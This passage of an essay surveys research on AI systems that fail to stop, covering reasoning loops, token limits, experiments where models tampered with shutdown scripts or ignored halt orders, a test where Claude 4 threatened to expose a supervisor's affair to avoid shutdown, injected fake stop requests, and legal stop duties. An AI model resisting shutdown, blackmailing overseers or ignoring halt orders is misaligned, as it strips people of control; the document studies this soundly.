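| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, wrote about as much as usual. The three reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as usual, and only o1 pointed out the missing information more often than GPT-4o did. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

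The models usually detected the flaw in an unanswerable question. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about the question in 95.5 per cent of its responses, on average at about the second step, but then went back over the wording and guessed at what the user meant. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training that doesn't sufficiently reward stopping early on an unsolvable task. They also passed the habit to another model by training it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable questions, after which it wrote longer answers and declined less often.

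These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But OpenAI's agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Loops and token limits

Some runs don't end. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. When the software always chose the most probable next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a related 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37 per cent.

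Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take the right next step 70 per cent of the time and restate a known fact 30 per cent of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70 per cent evenly over all five, giving each 14 per cent. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice. The model then faces nearly the same choice again, and each repetition makes another more likely. Choosing tokens more randomly breaks most loops, but the responses remain longer than necessary. This looping isn't resistance to shutdown, since it would occur even if the model had no information about shutdown.

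Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (*Token Budget Saturation*, 2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It finished 113 of them and got 96.5 per cent of those right. It was still reasoning at the limit on the other 87, and only 11.5 per cent of its answers to those were right. The unfinished runs used about 65 per cent of all the tokens.

Cutting off such runs early would save a lot of computation, but nobody can yet identify them reliably. A problem's position in the contest, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than a fifth of the variation in which runs finished. Oladri and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome from the model's internal activity after 50 tokens. Their predictor scored 0.615, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

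A token limit ends any run, but it may leave the user with nothing. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) examined 942 clinical-case runs that reached their limit and found that only 14 had produced any visible text. In this respect the models resemble contract algorithms. A higher limit doesn't always help. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a model that had reached a limit of 4,096 tokens kept reaching the limit after the researchers raised it.

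Developers can instead force the model to stop reasoning and answer. On two easier sets of maths problems, Oladri and colleagues did this after only 256 tokens, and the model kept at least 95 per cent of its uncapped accuracy. The cap should cover the answer as well as the reasoning, because *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) found that the answer can also run on until it reaches the limit.

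Failure to stop seems to be worst in small models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that a limit of 32,000 tokens was needed for small Qwen models that otherwise reasoned indefinitely, but that larger models in the same families appeared to finish much more reliably.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown warning

Token limits work because ordinary software outside the model enforces them. The best-known experiment on interruption gave models a chance to tamper with such software. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2026, and Thorstad summarises the results. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still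 answered later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the user added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and in 2 per cent when the user gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

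In 2025, after Palisade first reported that models had interfered with their own shutdown, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions caused the behaviour. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. In a similar setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the command that would shut it down in 7 per cent of runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when the user had told it to comply. In most of the remaining runs, it wrote in its reasoning about whether the warning was part of the puzzle.

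Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence and that it should keep using the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied when they said a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown request came only after it had finished the problems. The new instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini.

A one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated both results on a small scale. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs when the system prompt, which sets a model's standing instructions, included an instruction to allow it. Palisade had found 23.4 per cent. With wording based on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, the model never resisted in 100 runs, though a true rate of 2 or 3 per cent could also produce that result.

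The two groups disagree less about the cause than this exchange suggests. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, already attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks. The effect of clearer instructions is evidence against a drive to survive, but not against a drive to finish the task. Resistance caused by a drive to finish the task could still be dangerous, and the argument about instrumental subgoals predicts it. A machine that kept a town's pumps running against orders because it had not yet filled the reservoir would cause the same flood as one trying to survive. Encouragingly, a sentence in the prompt can outweigh the task, though it might do less against a goal that a model had acquired in training, which neither experiment tested.

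Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude that future machines would resist shutdown during a catastrophe:

- None of the models was doing anything harmful.
- The evidence comes from one study of one task.
- The problem lies largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
- Clearer instructions, or an explanation of the request, removed the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

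In Palisade's tests, o4-mini also resisted shutdown in almost a quarter of runs despite an instruction to allow it, which weakens the point about Grok 4. Clear instructions are a good remedy when an operator has foreseen the conflict, but many accidents happen because nobody foresaw it. Thorstad is right that solving maths problems is very different from causing a catastrophe. Later experiments have tested a wider range of tasks, but not tasks with higher stakes.

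### Telling an agent to stop partway through a job

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (June 2026) tested whether agents would stop when ordered to halt during a routine server check. The order appeared after an agent's first or second command, either at the end of that command's output or as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. They mentioned the order in all 20 runs where it came as a message, but in none of the 20 where it came with the output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs in the same setting.

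All three models were old by then. A stronger objection is that ignoring the notice may have been the right policy. Agents read web pages, files and program output written by strangers, and attackers hide instructions in them. If an agent obeyed every order to halt, any of those strangers could switch it off.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tests how an agent responds to a request to stop when it can check who sent the request. The test takes a recording of an agent's work, cuts it off at a random point, inserts the request and records what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding software to verify the operator's digital signature. The requests come in six forms, including a plain order, a production emergency and a warning that the agent has used 95 per cent of its token budget.

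Seven models received each form of request to stop at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. On average, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on recordings from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair; 3.6 per cent on those from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents; and 1.4 per cent on those from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' actual sessions with coding agents.

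Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a version without the signature check. They also hid one of the stop requests in files and query results that the agent would read during its task. The agent was supposed to ignore the request when it appeared there. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request (out of 32) |
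|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, most of the models that obeyed real requests were also easy to fool. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests, but it also kept running after almost a quarter of the real ones. With the check, it stopped after every real request. This is good evidence that doubts about a request's source explain much of the failure to stop. However, the version with the check also named a trusted operator, listed the agent's options and reminded it that it could verify the request, so the signature may not explain all of the improvement.

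In SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the software had confirmed the signature. Some models put the task first or wrote that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." But in about a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a clumsy reply than resistance.

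Grok 4.6 did far better in *ShutdownMod* than Grok 4 did in Palisade's experiment, but this does not show that xAI has fixed the problem, because the tests differ. Palisade's models could tamper with a script, while the models in *ShutdownMod* only had to answer a request. *ShutdownMod* also ends with the model's reply, so it does not show whether a model that agrees to stop would stay stopped.

*ShutdownMod* also does not test whether an agent would prevent people from making a shutdown request, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier experiment described by Thorstad did test this. Claude 4 was given fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models. The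 researchers suggest that the models may have been imitating human loyalty found in their training data.

Even a 3.6 per cent failure rate matters to a company that runs many agents, because if it told 1,000 of them to stop, about 36 would keep working. The company can avoid relying on the agents' cooperation by having the software that runs them cut them off. Munirathinam tested such a mechanism on six models, and it ended all 120 runs, compared with 23 per cent when the models decided for themselves. It would not stop a copy that an agent had already started on another computer.

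### Noticing that something needs to stop

A stop mechanism helps only if somebody decides to use it. *The Law of Stop* illustrates this with an accident at an underground station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually pressed it, but the man died ten days later.

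Everyone could see the danger there, whereas an AI agent may do harm on a computer that nobody is watching. Even after Hugging Face announced the July attack, for example, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Logs and alerts help only if the people who receive them understand them and have the authority to act.

The article also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Of the 1,213 kept for analysis, about 80 per cent ended without anyone stopping the system. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could often have intervened in practice, but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, people more often lacked the technical means to intervene.

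People may succeed in stopping AI systems more often than the 80 per cent figure suggests, because a system that someone halts before it does harm is unlikely to appear in a database of incidents. Harm that nobody noticed won't appear there either, so the database provides little evidence about the systems that are hardest to stop.

### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. This requires more than an off switch, which might leave a sluice gate open. A separate provision requires organisations using a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

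These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose, so an agent that repairs ordinary software may not be covered.

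*The Law of Stop* argues that even with a perfect stop button, the law would still have to settle the main questions: who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it, whose knowledge counts and when the system may start again. It surveyed forty rules and frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none answered all these questions. No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation.

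In June 2026 the United States government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It complained that the bypass was narrow and already known, and restored full access on 1 July after training a filter to block the bypass. Anthropic had the technical means to stop the service, and the dispute was about who should decide to stop it and on what evidence.

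The article proposes a duty to keep several ways of stopping an agent, so that it does not keep running if one of them fails. For instance, a cloud provider might cut off the agent's computers while another company revokes its passwords. The article also recommends giving public authorities emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, giving supervisors access to the evidence they need, and having backup arrangements in case a stop fails. A mistaken order under such powers could switch off a system that a hospital depends on, and the article accepts that the law has to guard against stopping too much as well as too little.

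*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly advises engineers to place shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them, and to let operators slow, pause or isolate an agent before shutting it down completely. It also recommends that whoever controls the computers on which the agent acts reverse its effects where necessary. But *The Law of Stop* found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model already in operation.
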